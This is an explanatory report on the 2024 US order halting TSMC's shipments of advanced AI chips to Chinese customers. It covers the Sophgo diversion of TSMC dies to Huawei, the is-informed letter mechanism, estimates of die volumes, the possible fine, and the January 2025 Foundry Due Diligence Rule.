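# The 2024 US order halting TSMC's shipments of advanced AI chips to Chinese customers

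## How did a chip made by TSMC end up in Huawei's AI processor?

In November 2024 the US Department of Commerce ordered Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the world's largest contract chipmaker, to stop shipping certain advanced AI chips to customers in China. Some weeks earlier TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart to study them, had found a chip made by TSMC inside an AI processor from Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and electronics company. US export controls had barred TSMC from supplying Huawei since 2020. The chip matched those TSMC had been making for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that denies any business with Huawei. In January 2025 the department issued a general rule on what chip manufacturers must check before they ship.

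### Foundries and export controls

Most companies that design advanced chips don't own a factory. They send their designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. The foundry prints many copies of the design onto a silicon wafer, and each copy is called a die once it is cut out. A packaging company then mounts one or more dies in the finished processor and, for most data-centre AI chips, adds stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside them. The industry names each generation of manufacturing technology, or process node, by a length in nanometres. That length no longer corresponds to the size of any part of the chip, but a 7 nm die still has more transistors per square millimetre than a 16 or 14 nm one.

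Huawei relied heavily on TSMC to make its chips. According to CSIS, a Washington think tank, only Apple and Huawei sold phones with 7 nm processors in late 2018, and TSMC made the processors for both. TSMC also made Huawei's first large AI processor, the Ascend 910, which was in production by 2019.

That year the United States put Huawei on the Entity List (Fortune, 2024), which names foreign parties to whom nobody may supply controlled items without a licence. The list is part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces. Most chips made in Taiwan fell outside the EAR, so the listing alone did not stop TSMC. In 2020 BIS addressed this with the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to certain goods made abroad with US technology or equipment, and TSMC's factories use American equipment.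 TSMC says in its annual report for 2022 that the US tightened its measures against Huawei in May and August 2020, and that it discontinued shipments to Huawei from 15 September 2020.

A separate set of controls, dating from October 2022, depends on the chip and the country it is going to, whoever the customer is. The original version restricted chips that exceeded thresholds for both processing power and interconnect speed, as Allen, a CSIS analyst, explained in written testimony to a House committee. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI chips, responded with models that had slower interconnects, which it could sell in China legally. In October 2023 BIS dropped the interconnect test and redefined the top category of controlled AI chip, 3A090.a, by computing performance. The regulation's measure is:

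Total processing performance = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each such operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and the factor of 2 counts those as two steps. Bit length is the size of the numbers involved. The calculation adds up all the processing units on the chip and, where a chip can work at several bit lengths, uses the one with the highest result. Under the text in force in late 2024, a chip falls into 3A090.a in either of two cases:

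- its total processing performance is 4,800 or more;
- its total processing performance is 1,600 or more and its "performance density" is 5.92 or more.

Performance density is total processing performance divided by die area in square millimetres, counting only the area made with the non-planar transistors used at 16/14 nm and below. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres are excluded from the category if their total processing performance is below 4,800.

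By 2023, US rules barred TSMC from making chips for Huawei and required it to get a licence before making chips above these thresholds for any customer in China.

### The teardown and the Sophgo order

Huawei never formally launched the Ascend 910B, the successor to the 910, but it was on sale. According to Bloomberg's *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC*, researchers had spotted it in servers as early as 2022, and the search company Baidu ordered more than 1,000 units in 2023. Observers generally assumed that Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's leading foundry, was making it. They had some reason to, since TechInsights had already traced the processor of a 2023 Huawei phone to SMIC's 7 nm technology.

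TechInsights bought a Huawei accelerator card, the Atlas 300T A2, ground down its processor and found that the die came from TSMC. heise online's *Surprise* set out three possible explanations at the time: Huawei was using up stock bought before the 2020 cut-off, TSMC was still supplying it directly or through third parties, or SMIC had learned to copy TSMC's technology more exactly than anyone expected. Old stock was a reasonable guess, since Huawei had released a laptop in late 2023 with a TSMC processor made in 2020.

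TSMC's disclosures suggest that the chip more likely came from another customer's order than from a stockpile Huawei had bought for itself. After learning of the finding, TSMC notified the US government about two weeks before the story reached the press on 22 October 2024, according to a person who spoke to Reuters. In its annual report for 2024, TSMC confirmed that in October it had told the US and Taiwanese authorities that one type of a customer's chip "might have been diverted to a restricted entity" or built into such an entity's product.

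BIS officials met TSMC executives in mid-October to discuss, among other things, whether distributors were giving China access to restricted technology. One person told Bloomberg that the meeting was collaborative and did not cover the TechInsights report. When the finding became public, TSMC repeated that it had not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020 and said it was not aware of any investigation into it. Huawei said it had not produced any chips through TSMC since the 2020 rule changes and had never launched the 910B.

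Reuters named Sophgo in a report that Contrary Research dates to 26 October. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that Sophgo had ordered chips from TSMC that matched the one in the 910B, and that TSMC had suspended shipments to Sophgo. Reuters could not determine how the chip got into Huawei's product. Sophgo responded on its website that it had no direct or indirect business with Huawei and complied with US export controls.

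Sophgo was a real chip designer whose products included processors for video analysis and urban management, according to DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese trade publication. It was also an affiliate of Bitmain, which makes cryptocurrency-mining machines. TrendForce's *Huawei’s Proxy Tactics for Advanced Chips Expose New U.S. Sanctions Loophole* (2024) relays Chinese reporting that a Bitmain co-founder, Micree Zhan, held over 20% of Sophgo through several layers of shareholders, and that the company's early legal representatives and executive directors included former Huawei employees. These ties are reasons for suspicion but fall well short of showing that Huawei controlled Sophgo.

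### What the public record leaves out

TSMC almost certainly made the 910B's die. TechInsights (2025) has confirmed that it analysed the chip's package and die, although it sells the results only to subscribers. Strom reported for DIGITIMES, in *TSMC, Samsung components still found in Huawei's Ascend 910C*, that TechInsights later found TSMC components in the newer Ascend 910C too, which holds two of the same dies.

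The evidence on Sophgo is less direct. It consists of what unnamed people told Reuters, TSMC's decision to cut the company off, and the US government's later decision to put it on the Entity List. In a letter to BIS, the House Select Committee on China (2026) calls Sophgo Huawei's "front company", through which Huawei obtained millions of dies in 2023 and 2024. For this, the letter cites an article by SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, so it adds no independent evidence. In a separate report, the committee describes Sophgo as a design firm that ordered the dies as if they were its own products and then diverted them. The two descriptions differ, and a foundry's background checks would not be equally likely to catch a front company and an established business that took on an illicit order.

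Accounts of how the chips physically reached Huawei rest only on trade gossip and official hints. Industry sources cited by TrendForce say that a third party orders the chips and brings them back to China, where other firms separate them and package them into AI processors. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (March 2025) attributes the orders to multiple Huawei "shell companies" and cites an unnamed Taiwanese official who told the New York Times that the chips ended up with Huawei. Nobody has published an invoice, shipping record or payment record showing how the dies moved from TSMC to Huawei or who in between knew about it.

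### How many dies?

Early estimates of the volume were small. Two days after Reuters named Sophgo, SemiAnalysis's *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) said that Huawei had obtained "thousands" of advanced wafers through Bitmain, Sophgo and other Chinese design firms. The article described this as a serious failure of enforcement but a low volume next to SMIC's output, which it estimated at tens of thousands of wafers of the main 910B die.

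Within six months, the assessment had reversed. Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million 910B dies and that Huawei now had all of them. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, estimated that TSMC had made nearly 3 million chips that matched Sophgo's design and "likely" went to Huawei, according to Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025), a reprint of a Reuters story from 8 April. A week later, *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) gave SemiAnalysis's new estimate that about $500 million of 7 nm wafers bought through Sophgo had yielded 2.9 million dies. SemiAnalysis now held that TSMC had made the vast majority of 910B and 910C processors, and that every sample acquired by the US government, TechInsights and others contained TSMC dies.

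None of these sources explains its method publicly, but the SemiAnalysis numbers can be checked against each other. Patel and colleagues equate 2.9 million dies with 800,000 Ascend 910Bs, which use one die each, and 1.05 million 910Cs, which use two, and the totals match exactly. The research group Epoch AI puts each die at about 665 square millimetres. Roughly 80 dies of that size fit on a standard 300 mm wafer, so 2.9 million would take at least 36,000 wafers, plus more to make up for faulty dies. A total price of $500 million works out to at most about $14,000 a wafer, which is plausible for this class of technology. The wafer count is also well above the "thousands" that SemiAnalysis gave in October 2024.

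These estimates are consistent, but that does not confirm them. In ChinaTalk's *Dylan Breaks Huawei and Tariffs Right*, the speaker, apparently Patel, said he had not been able to validate the $500 million figure personally. Heim's estimate and SemiAnalysis's appeared eight days apart and may draw on the same information. The House committee's "nearly three million" came later and does not appear to be a new count. The officials' figure of more than 2 million is the most likely to be independent, and it is compatible with the higher figure. The evidence supports an estimate of more than 2 million dies, possibly close to 3 million, but probably nothing more precise.

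CSIS calculated that even the lower figure of 2 million dies would be enough for 1 million Ascend 910Cs before packaging losses. Industry sources said about 75% of units survived packaging, which would leave some 750,000 working processors. CSIS compared the stockpile with the 1 million H20s, chips designed for the Chinese market, that Nvidia reportedly shipped to China in 2024. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) says this stockpile, or "die bank", sustained Huawei's AI chip production through 2024 and 2025 while SMIC was still struggling to raise its output.

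### Could TSMC have recognised the design?

Several commentators thought TSMC must have known what it was making. heise online argued that neither Huawei nor a front company could order chips from TSMC without the foundry realising what they were. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest AI processors were allegedly made by TSMC* called it impossible to slip so complex a design past TSMC under an intermediary's name. The article also mentions an earlier plan to have the 910B made at TSMC, which the foundry reportedly discovered and refused. If so, TSMC had more reason than most to be suspicious.

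However, the 910B is not a copy of the chip that TSMC used to make for Huawei. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined* discusses images of the two dies that show significant differences, including fewer cores on the 910B. If the industry account of the route is correct, TSMC also would have handled only the compute die, without the memory and companion dies that complete an Ascend processor. An analyst quoted in GZERO Media's *US takes a close look at TSMC and Huawei* said it would be surprising if TSMC had supplied Huawei knowingly, given the legal and political risks and the $6.6 billion in US subsidies it was due to receive for its Arizona factories.

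Heim argued that even if TSMC did not recognise Huawei's involvement, the design was plainly for AI, and TSMC should not have made it for any company headquartered in China, especially given the risk of diversion to a firm like Huawei. Published figures support his view. Patel, Nishball and Xie credit a Huawei system of 384 Ascend 910Cs with 300 petaflops (300,000 trillion operations a second) at 16-bit precision. Divided among the system's 768 dies, that is about 390 trillion operations a second each. Multiplying by 16 bits gives a total processing performance of roughly 6,250 (the factor of 2 is already in the operation count), and dividing that by the die's area of 665 square millimetres gives a performance density of about 9.4. Both are well above the 3A090.a thresholds. A die of this size would need to lose more than a third of its calculated performance to fall outside the category.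 However, some of the dies date from 2023, and the interconnect test still applied for most of that year.

In its annual report for 2025, TSMC says its place in the supply chain limits what it can see of the final product and its user, and that export controls often depend on performance characteristics "that foundries may not be able to verify independently". This defence has some merit, because peak performance depends on clock speed and on how many cores the customer intends to switch on, and a dishonest customer can understate both. It is less convincing here, because a company known for video-analysis chips ordered a die of this size by the million. That was reason to ask questions even without a reliable specification.

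To prove a violation of the Huawei-specific part of the foreign direct product rule, the government would have to show that TSMC had "knowledge" of Huawei's involvement, which the Export Administration Regulations define to include awareness of a high probability. The public evidence does not settle whether TSMC's staff suspected Huawei. The controls on advanced chips depend on the chip's performance and its connection to China, and TSMC knew that Sophgo was based there. The case for a violation is therefore stronger under those controls.

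### The investigation and the possible fine

By April 2025 the Commerce Department was investigating TSMC's work for Sophgo, and sources told Reuters that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. They based the figure on export control regulations that allow a fine of up to twice the value of the transactions. Doubling SemiAnalysis's estimate of $500 million also gives $1 billion. Commerce declined to comment. TSMC said it was committed to complying with the law and was cooperating.

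Some accounts have presented this possible fine as a fact. Patel, Nishball and Xie wrote a week later that TSMC "is being fined $1 billion". But Reuters had reported that no public action had been taken, and that Commerce would normally begin with a proposed charging letter, which lists the alleged violations and gives the company 30 days to respond. No such letter to TSMC has become public.

Later evidence also suggests the case is unresolved. In February 2026 the equipment maker Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million over shipments to SMIC. Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026) described this as the second-highest penalty in BIS history, behind the $300 million that the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay in 2023 for selling to Huawei. A billion-dollar fine on TSMC would have exceeded both. TSMC's annual report for 2025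 lists a patent dispute as its only material legal proceeding and says the company is still answering the authorities' requests for information about the chip it reported in October 2024. In August 2026 the House committee still referred to a "potential" $1 billion penalty.

The two settlements suggest a wide range of possible fines. Applied Materials paid the statutory maximum, twice the $126 million value of its shipments. Seagate paid $300 million on more than $1.1 billion of sales, or a little over a quarter. At Seagate's ratio, the fine on $500 million of wafers would be under $140 million. Jeffrey Kessler, who now runs BIS, called the reports of TSMC chips reaching Huawei "a huge concern" at his nomination hearing in February 2025 and said strong enforcement was critical.

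## What did the November 2024 order require, and what did it change?

The order required TSMC to stop shipping certain chips to Chinese customers from 11 November 2024. It covered chips of 7 nm or more advanced designs that power AI accelerators and graphics processing units (GPUs), the processors most AI developers use to train and run their models. The Commerce Department sent the order as a letter and has not published the text. These terms come from *US ordered TSMC to halt shipments to China of chips* (Freifeld and Potkin, 2024), a Reuters story that relies on one unnamed source.

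Reports from TSMC's customers partly support the story. On Friday 8 November, the Chinese semiconductor site Ijiwei reported that TSMC had told Chinese chip designers about the suspension. The Financial Times reported the same, citing three people, according to Reuters' *TSMC to suspend production of advanced AI chips for China from Monday* (2024). Executives at a handful of mainland AI chip designers then confirmed the suspension to Caixin but said TSMC had given them no details, according to *TSMC Suspends Shipments of More Advanced Chips to Mainland Clients, Sources Say* (2024).

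These reports are better evidence that the halt happened than of who decided on it. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to stop supplying advanced AI processors* attributed the halt to TSMC wanting to strengthen its internal controls and prepare for new US limits. Wu (2024), in *TSMC halts supply of 7nm and below AI chips to mainland China*, cited an insider who called it a temporary measure that the US government had forced on the company. TSMC may well have had both reasons. But Reuters' account of a formal letter is more specific, and neither Commerce nor TSMC denied it when asked.

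The halt almost certainly began on Monday 11 November, the date given by Reuters, Ijiwei and DIGITIMES. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that TSMC halted shipments that day. *Further Chip Restrictions on China*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives 13 November but attributes it only to "multiple reports".

### How an is-informed letter works

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, a notice by which its Bureau of Industry and Security imposes a licence requirement on a named company without first changing the published rules. Several sections of the bureau's Export Administration Regulations grant this power for different risks. Section 744.21 covers military use, and Section 744.23, *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*, covers supercomputers and advanced chip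 production in China and other countries under a US arms embargo. No public account identifies the section that the TSMC letter cited.

Under section 744.23, as it read in February 2025, BIS could tell a company that it needed a licence for a specific export to a certain end user if there was "an unacceptable risk" that the item would go to one of the uses the section restricted. Only the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration, or someone acting at that official's direction, could give the notice. If the notice was oral, a signed written notice had to follow within two working days.

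A company that receives the notice needs a licence for every transaction the notice covers. The section's general prohibition, by contrast, applies only when the exporter has "knowledge" of the forbidden use, and TSMC's knowledge is the disputed point in the Sophgo affair. For shipments covered by the letter, the government would no longer have to prove what TSMC knew about a customer.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had milder options. Its *Guidance to Industry on BIS Actions Identifying Transaction Parties of Diversion Risk* (2024), issued four months before the order, also describes "red flag" letters, which warn a company that a particular customer may have passed on goods illegally. The company must then investigate, but it can go ahead without a licence if it finds a satisfactory explanation. By contrast, a company that ships without the licence required by an is-informed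 letter violates the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) and faces the same administrative or criminal penalties as for any other breach.

According to the guidance, each is-informed letter sets out which items or activities need a licence, how to apply and how BIS will review applications. The order therefore imposed a licensing requirement, although its immediate effect was to halt shipments. TrendForce's *Four Key Takeaways on TSMC's Reported Halt* (2024) cites a report that TSMC would submit each customer's project for review and start production only after receiving a permit. Chen and Shen's *Five key impacts of TSMC's 7nm AI chip sales halt to China* reported that AI chip projects begun after 11 November would need Commerce Department approval.

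Nobody outside the government and TSMC knows how strict the review was meant to be, but the published policy in section 744.23 gives some idea. BIS presumes that it will refuse applications for customers headquartered in China, but it reviews applications for AI chips case by case if the chips fall outside 3A090.a or are not for data centres. If the TSMC letter followed the same policy, a Chinese company's smaller chip had some chance of approval, while its large data-centre chip had very little.

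BIS had good reasons to prefer a letter to a rule in November 2024. Freifeld and Potkin noted that a letter avoids a lengthy rule-writing process. The Biden administration had drafted new controls on chipmaking equipment and planned to add about 120 Chinese companies to the Entity List, but it had missed its August target for publishing them. Donald Trump had just won the presidential election, so the officials in charge had about ten weeks left. A letter also let them act without publishing their criteria. Publishing the criteria would have helped anyone trying to design around them. The known leak was at TSMC, so a letter to that one company was enough to deal with the immediate problem.

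### Earlier and later letters

The best-known precedent dates from the end of August 2022, when Nvidia and its rival AMD disclosed new US restrictions on selling their top AI chips to China and Russia. Nvidia warned that it could lose up to $400 million in sales, Fortune (2022) reported. According to its securities filing, quoted in Security Systems News' *Sale of top AI chips to be halted with China*, the requirement covered the A100 and H100 chips and any future Nvidia chip that roughly matched the A100 in both peak performance and the speed of its connections to other chips. The government cited the risk of military use. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *Trade Matters* (2022) linked the letter imposing the requirement to section 744.21 and observed that BIS rarely used such letters.

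About six weeks later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) applied similar limits to every exporter of such chips. BIS also turned its 2022 letters to the equipment makers Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA into rules for the whole industry. In these cases, the letters were a stopgap while BIS finished the regulation.

Since then, BIS has used letters more often and has not always followed them with a rule. In October 2023, Nancy Fischer, a trade lawyer at Pillsbury, said BIS was sending more of them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023). She said some recipients thought the letters were unfair because BIS did not always send similar ones to their competitors.

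The Trump administration has used the power too. On 9 April 2025 the government informed Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell H20 chips to China, according to the company's securities filing (NVIDIA, 2025). Nvidia had designed the H20 to fall within the published limits, so the notice stopped sales that had been lawful until then. The government's stated reason was the risk that the chips would be used in a Chinese supercomputer, one of the dangers listed in section 744.23. Nvidia expected to take $5.5 billion in charges, according to *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*.

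In April 2026 Commerce sent letters telling at least a handful of equipment makers to halt certain shipments to two facilities of Hua Hong, China's second-largest chipmaker. The Standard's *US orders chip equipment companies to halt some shipments*, a reprint of a Reuters story, notes that the restrictions in such letters have not always become regulations under Trump. The TSMC letter fit the earlier pattern of letters followed by regulations, since BIS issued a general rule for chip manufacturers two months later.

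### Which chips and customers did it cover?

Before the order, the main test of an AI chip for a Chinese customer was whether it exceeded the 3A090.a performance thresholds. For some chips below those thresholds, BIS had created an exception called Notified Advanced Computing. The exporter sent BIS the chip's total processing performance, performance density and data sheet, and could then ship certain models to China without a licence. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Launches Process for New Chip Export Notification Requirement* (2023) called these chips "gray-zone" semiconductors. Chips with even lower performance needed neither a licence nor a notification under these performance controls.

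Reuters reported that the order applied to chips based on their process node and type. TSMC could lawfully have shipped a modest AI chip made at 7 nm on 10 November, but needed a licence to ship it the next day. According to Chinascope's summary of a report in the Singapore newspaper *Lianhe Zaobao*, the suspension applied whether or not the customer was on a US control list.

This test suited a foundry better than the old one did. TSMC has said it cannot always verify a chip's performance independently, but it always knows which process it is using. It still had to decide what counted as an AI chip. TrendForce relayed market speculation about four criteria:

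- a transistor count above 300 billion;
- a die larger than 300 square millimetres;
- the use of HBM;
- the use of CoWoS, TSMC's technology for mounting processors and memory side by side in one package.

The first figure is probably a slip for 30 billion, because even Nvidia's H100 has only 80 billion transistors. The same report suggested that the order mainly targeted chips for training AI models, and that chips for inference (running a trained model) might be allowed. None of this is confirmed. Reuters' source spoke of "certain sophisticated chips", so the letter may well have contained an unreported size or performance limit.

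BIS can use its is-informed power only for items "subject to the EAR", and a chip made in Taiwan generally meets that condition only if a foreign direct product rule applies to it. Such a rule clearly applied to chips above the performance thresholds, but if the letter also covered weaker chips, no public document explains the legal basis. TSMC had little incentive to dispute the legal basis while Commerce was investigating how its chips had reached Huawei.

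Ijiwei reported that the suspension did not affect smartphone and automotive chips. According to Wu, who relied on the Chinese outlet Icsmart, Washington had wanted to bar Chinese companies from TSMC's 7 nm and more advanced processes for every kind of chip, and TSMC argued for limiting the ban to AI chips. If Icsmart was right, TSMC got most of what it wanted.

Chips for self-driving cars were harder to classify because they run AI models but go into vehicles, and early reports do not settle whether the order covered them. Tom's Hardware cited a report by Ijiwei that automotive chips were exempt, but it also expected a major setback for Horizon Robotics and Black Sesame, two Chinese companies that design chips for self-driving cars.

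The customers most often named were Alibaba and Baidu, which design AI processors for their own cloud services. Baidu's Kunlun chips were among those TSMC made. *Further Chip Restrictions on China* also lists Tencent, and mentions that ByteDance, TikTok's owner, had partnered with TSMC on AI chips. These companies had spent years designing chips for TSMC's processes and could not reuse the same files at another foundry, because each foundry has its own design rules. Nobody has publicly accused any of them of passing dies to Huawei.

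The cost to TSMC was manageable. According to TrendForce, China accounted for 11% to 13% of TSMC's revenue in 2023 and the first three quarters of 2024, and most orders for advanced processes came from the United States, Europe and Taiwan. TrendForce estimated that TSMC would lose roughly 5% to 8% of its revenue if scrutiny intensified or Washington put some Chinese customers on the Entity List, but expected demand from elsewhere to make up part of the loss.

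TSMC seems to have applied the order cautiously. By early December it had hired American lawyers to review its existing contracts and had put some Taiwanese chip companies' unfinished wafers on hold, according to a Commercial Times report cited in TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Enlists U.S. Legal Experts to Conduct Strict Contract Reviews* (2024). If that is accurate, the checks extended beyond customers based in mainland China, which would make sense because a Chinese buyer could also order through a Taiwanese design firm.

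### Reactions in Taiwan and Beijing

TSMC did not confirm the order but said it was a law-abiding company committed to complying with all applicable export controls. Taiwan's economy ministry told Reuters that TSMC regularly discussed export controls with the government and would follow domestic and international regulations. The ministry referred specific questions to the company.

Beijing's first official response came on 13 November from Zhu Fenglian, a spokeswoman for China's Taiwan Affairs Office. She accused the United States of "playing the Taiwan card" to raise tensions and said the order undermined the interests of Taiwanese companies, according to Reuters' *China says TSMC chip curbs undermine interests of Taiwan companies* (2024). The state newspaper China Daily also featured her remarks prominently in Zhang (2024), *'Order' to halt sales of chips raises tensions*.

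### Did it hurt Huawei?

The order probably had little effect on Huawei in the short run. TSMC had already suspended shipments to Sophgo in October, and a licence requirement applies only to future shipments. Huawei kept the dies it had, which US officials later estimated at more than 2 million.

The order's main use against Huawei was to block other intermediaries. Freifeld and Potkin wrote that it would let the US assess whether more companies were diverting chips to Huawei. That concern was realistic, since SemiAnalysis and CSIS have both described several intermediaries. Background checks might well miss the next one if it was an established designer like Sophgo. Stopping shipments to all Chinese AI chip designers at once avoided the need to identify the dishonest customers, but it seriously hurt the honest ones.

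The best public evidence on whether the order worked is the teardown of Huawei's Ascend 910C. TechInsights announced in August 2025 that it had completed its initial analyses. In October, Notebookcheck's *TSMC die and Samsung memory confirmed in Huawei 910C* reported that Huawei had packaged the processor's TSMC dies with older-generation high-bandwidth memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. TSMC replied that the processor was made with the die TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, "not with a more recently manufactured die or more advanced technology", and that production and sales of the chip had stopped since then.

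TSMC's reply is consistent with the view that Huawei was using up old stock, and no public evidence contradicts it. However, the reply comes from a company that may face a billion-dollar penalty, and a teardown of one product cannot rule out a leak through another. Even if no new dies reached Huawei after October 2024, the suspension of Sophgo might have been enough to stop them. The order's own effect would be visible only if investigators had found a second intermediary that it stopped, and no such case is public.

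Notebookcheck, drawing partly on SemiAnalysis, forecast that Huawei would produce 653,000 Ascend 910Cs and had enough TSMC dies to last until the summer of 2026, more than a year and a half after the order. At two dies each, that output would need 1.3 million dies before packaging losses, nearly half of the 2.9 million that SemiAnalysis estimated. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) was the tighter constraint. Huawei's foreign supply was running out, and it was reportedly removing memory from products that suppliers had packaged loosely so that it could be taken out.

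The order may also have helped Huawei. Alibaba and Baidu, which were designing alternatives to its processors, lost TSMC as their manufacturer, while Huawei still had a large stock of TSMC-made dies. But any designer that moved to SMIC would compete with Huawei for scarce 7 nm capacity. The available evidence doesn't show which effect was larger.

The letter to TSMC also did not bind other manufacturers, since BIS's guidance states that an is-informed letter applies only to its recipient. The headline of DIGITIMES's *US directive halts TSMC's sub-7nm supply to China* already suggested that Samsung and SMIC might fill the gap. SMIC is Chinese, and Washington limits its output mainly by restricting the equipment it can buy. Samsung had to follow the published controls on AI chips, but those depended on performance thresholds. Unless BIS had sent Samsung a letter too, it could accept an order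 that TSMC had to refuse, for a 7 nm AI chip below those thresholds.

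## How did the January 2025 rule extend the checks to every foundry?

On 15 January 2025, BIS released what became known as the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, which put all foundries under the same checks. The rule also covers outsourced semiconductor assembly and test companies (OSATs), which package dies into finished chips. As issued, it required these companies to treat every logic chip (one that processes data rather than storing it) made at 16/14 nm or below as a controlled AI chip, unless a party that BIS trusted confirmed that the chip fell below certain limits.

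### Was the order a forerunner of the rule?

The sequence of events suggests that BIS used the November letter to stop TSMC's shipments while it prepared an industry-wide rule. A Reuters story reprinted by Malay Mail (2025) said the new rules followed the curbs on TSMC and extended beyond that company, possibly to Samsung. BNN Bloomberg's *US unveils new rules to restrict flow of advanced chips to China* (2025) called the measures an acknowledgment that advanced chips were still reaching China and Russia, and cited the TSMC dies that ended up with Huawei. In August 2026, Alexandra Alper of Reuters described the rule as a response to the Sophgo revelations. She quoted John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on China, as saying its purpose was "to close the loophole that Huawei and Sophgo exploited".

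In the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) press release *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors to Enhance Foundry Due Diligence* (2025), Under Secretary Alan Estevez said the department was "holding foundries accountable for verifying that their chips are not being diverted". The release names Sophgo but mentions neither TSMC nor the 2024 order. The summary of the rule, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), attributes it to "requests from the public" for due diligence procedures. This explanation is probably true but incomplete. Commenters on the 2022 controls had often asked how to confirm that a chip was below the thresholds, but BIS also wrote later in the document that the risk of designers misrepresenting chips and diverting them was "not hypothetical", and that it had seen persistent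 evasion through intermediaries and shell companies.

The best textual evidence of a link between the rule and the TSMC order is a savings clause near the end of the preamble. It carried over exemptions that BIS had granted in the previous twelve months for items subject to a licence requirement imposed by individual notice under section 744.11(c) or 744.23(b). Section 744.23(b) contains one of the is-informed powers, and BIS had little reason to write such a clause unless at least one company held an is-informed letter. TSMC is the obvious candidate, although other companies receive these letters too.

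The rule also added a paragraph confirming that BIS can notify a company individually, by letter, that an item made abroad is subject to the EAR under a foreign direct product rule and needs a licence. BIS called this a clarification. The paragraph gave future letters to foreign foundries a clearer legal basis, but it came two months after the letter to TSMC.

### Sophgo goes on the Entity List

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a second rule the same day, *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), which added 16 entities: Sophgo and its affiliates, 14 of them in China and two in Singapore. BIS said it listed them because they supported the development of advanced chips that further China's weapons and surveillance programmes, supplied Chinese public security bodies, and posed "a risk of diversion to Huawei".

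The last reason is weaker than the press coverage might suggest. BIS did not state that Sophgo had diverted anything. The government can list a company if it has reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that the company is involved in activities contrary to US interests or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. An interagency committee can approve the listing by majority vote. The listing shows that US officials took the case against Sophgo seriously, but it does not establish how the dies reached Huawei.

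Sophgo's listing covers everything subject to the EAR, and BIS would refuse licences by default. The entries also carry a "footnote 4" designation, which applies a foreign direct product rule and so extends the restrictions to foreign foundries. TSMC had already stopped supplying Sophgo, so the listing mainly affected other suppliers.

### Why the existing guidance had failed

In October 2023 BIS had already issued a set of warning signs, or "red flags", to help foundries spot disguised AI chips. Under Red Flag 19, a product with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM probably needed a licence, whatever the customer claimed about its performance.

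By January 2025 BIS had concluded that this was inadequate. A chip with fewer than 50 billion transistors can still meet the 3A090.a thresholds, and a customer could order a die just under that count and have another company package it into something more powerful. A foundry may also be unable to check a chip's performance, because its contract may forbid it to analyse the design file, and performance is hard to determine from the file anyway. BIS therefore wanted a test based on the process node and the transistor count, which the foundry and the packaging company can measure between them.

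### The presumption

The rule covers "applicable advanced logic integrated circuits", which are logic chips made at the 16/14 nm node or below, or with non-planar transistors. A foundry or OSAT that wants to export one must presume that the chip falls under 3A090.a and that its designer made or marketed it for data centres. The second presumption removes the category's usual exclusion for weaker chips not meant for data centres.

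A company that cannot overcome the presumption must follow all the licence requirements for 3A090.a. In January 2025 these applied worldwide under the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS had released two days earlier. The presumption binds only foundries and OSATs, and it does not cover finished computers and similar equipment. In practice, it mostly applies when a foundry sends dies to the designer or to a packaging company.

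There were three ways to overcome it:

- **A trusted designer.** An "approved" or "authorized" designer provides a datasheet or other attestation showing that the chip's total processing performance and performance density are below the 3A090.a thresholds.
- **Packaging by the foundry.** The foundry packages the die itself, outside Macau and the countries in Country Group D:5 (those under a US arms embargo, including China), and attests that the finished chip is below the transistor limit.
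- **Packaging by an approved OSAT.** An OSAT on a list kept by BIS packages the chip and makes the same attestation.

The limit was 30 billion transistors for the finished package. For chips without HBM, it was to rise to 35 billion for exports completed in 2027 and 40 billion for those completed in 2029 or later. The text gives no figure for 2028, but BIS presumably meant the 35 billion limit to cover that year too.

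BIS initially named 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Taiwan's MediaTek. The approved OSAT list had 24 names, including Amkor, ASE, Samsung and TSMC. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* notes that there was no equivalent list of approved foundries. Companies could apply to join either list, unless they or their ultimate parent were headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country.

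Authorized designers did not need BIS's prior approval. Until 13 April 2026, any designer qualified if it met all of these conditions:

- its headquarters were in Taiwan or in Country Group A:1 or A:5, which WilmerHale describes as close US allies;
- it was not located in Macau or a D:5 country and had no ultimate parent there;
- it agreed to give the foundry information for reports to BIS.

After that date, a designer would also have to apply for approved status, and its authorization would lapse 180 days after the application.

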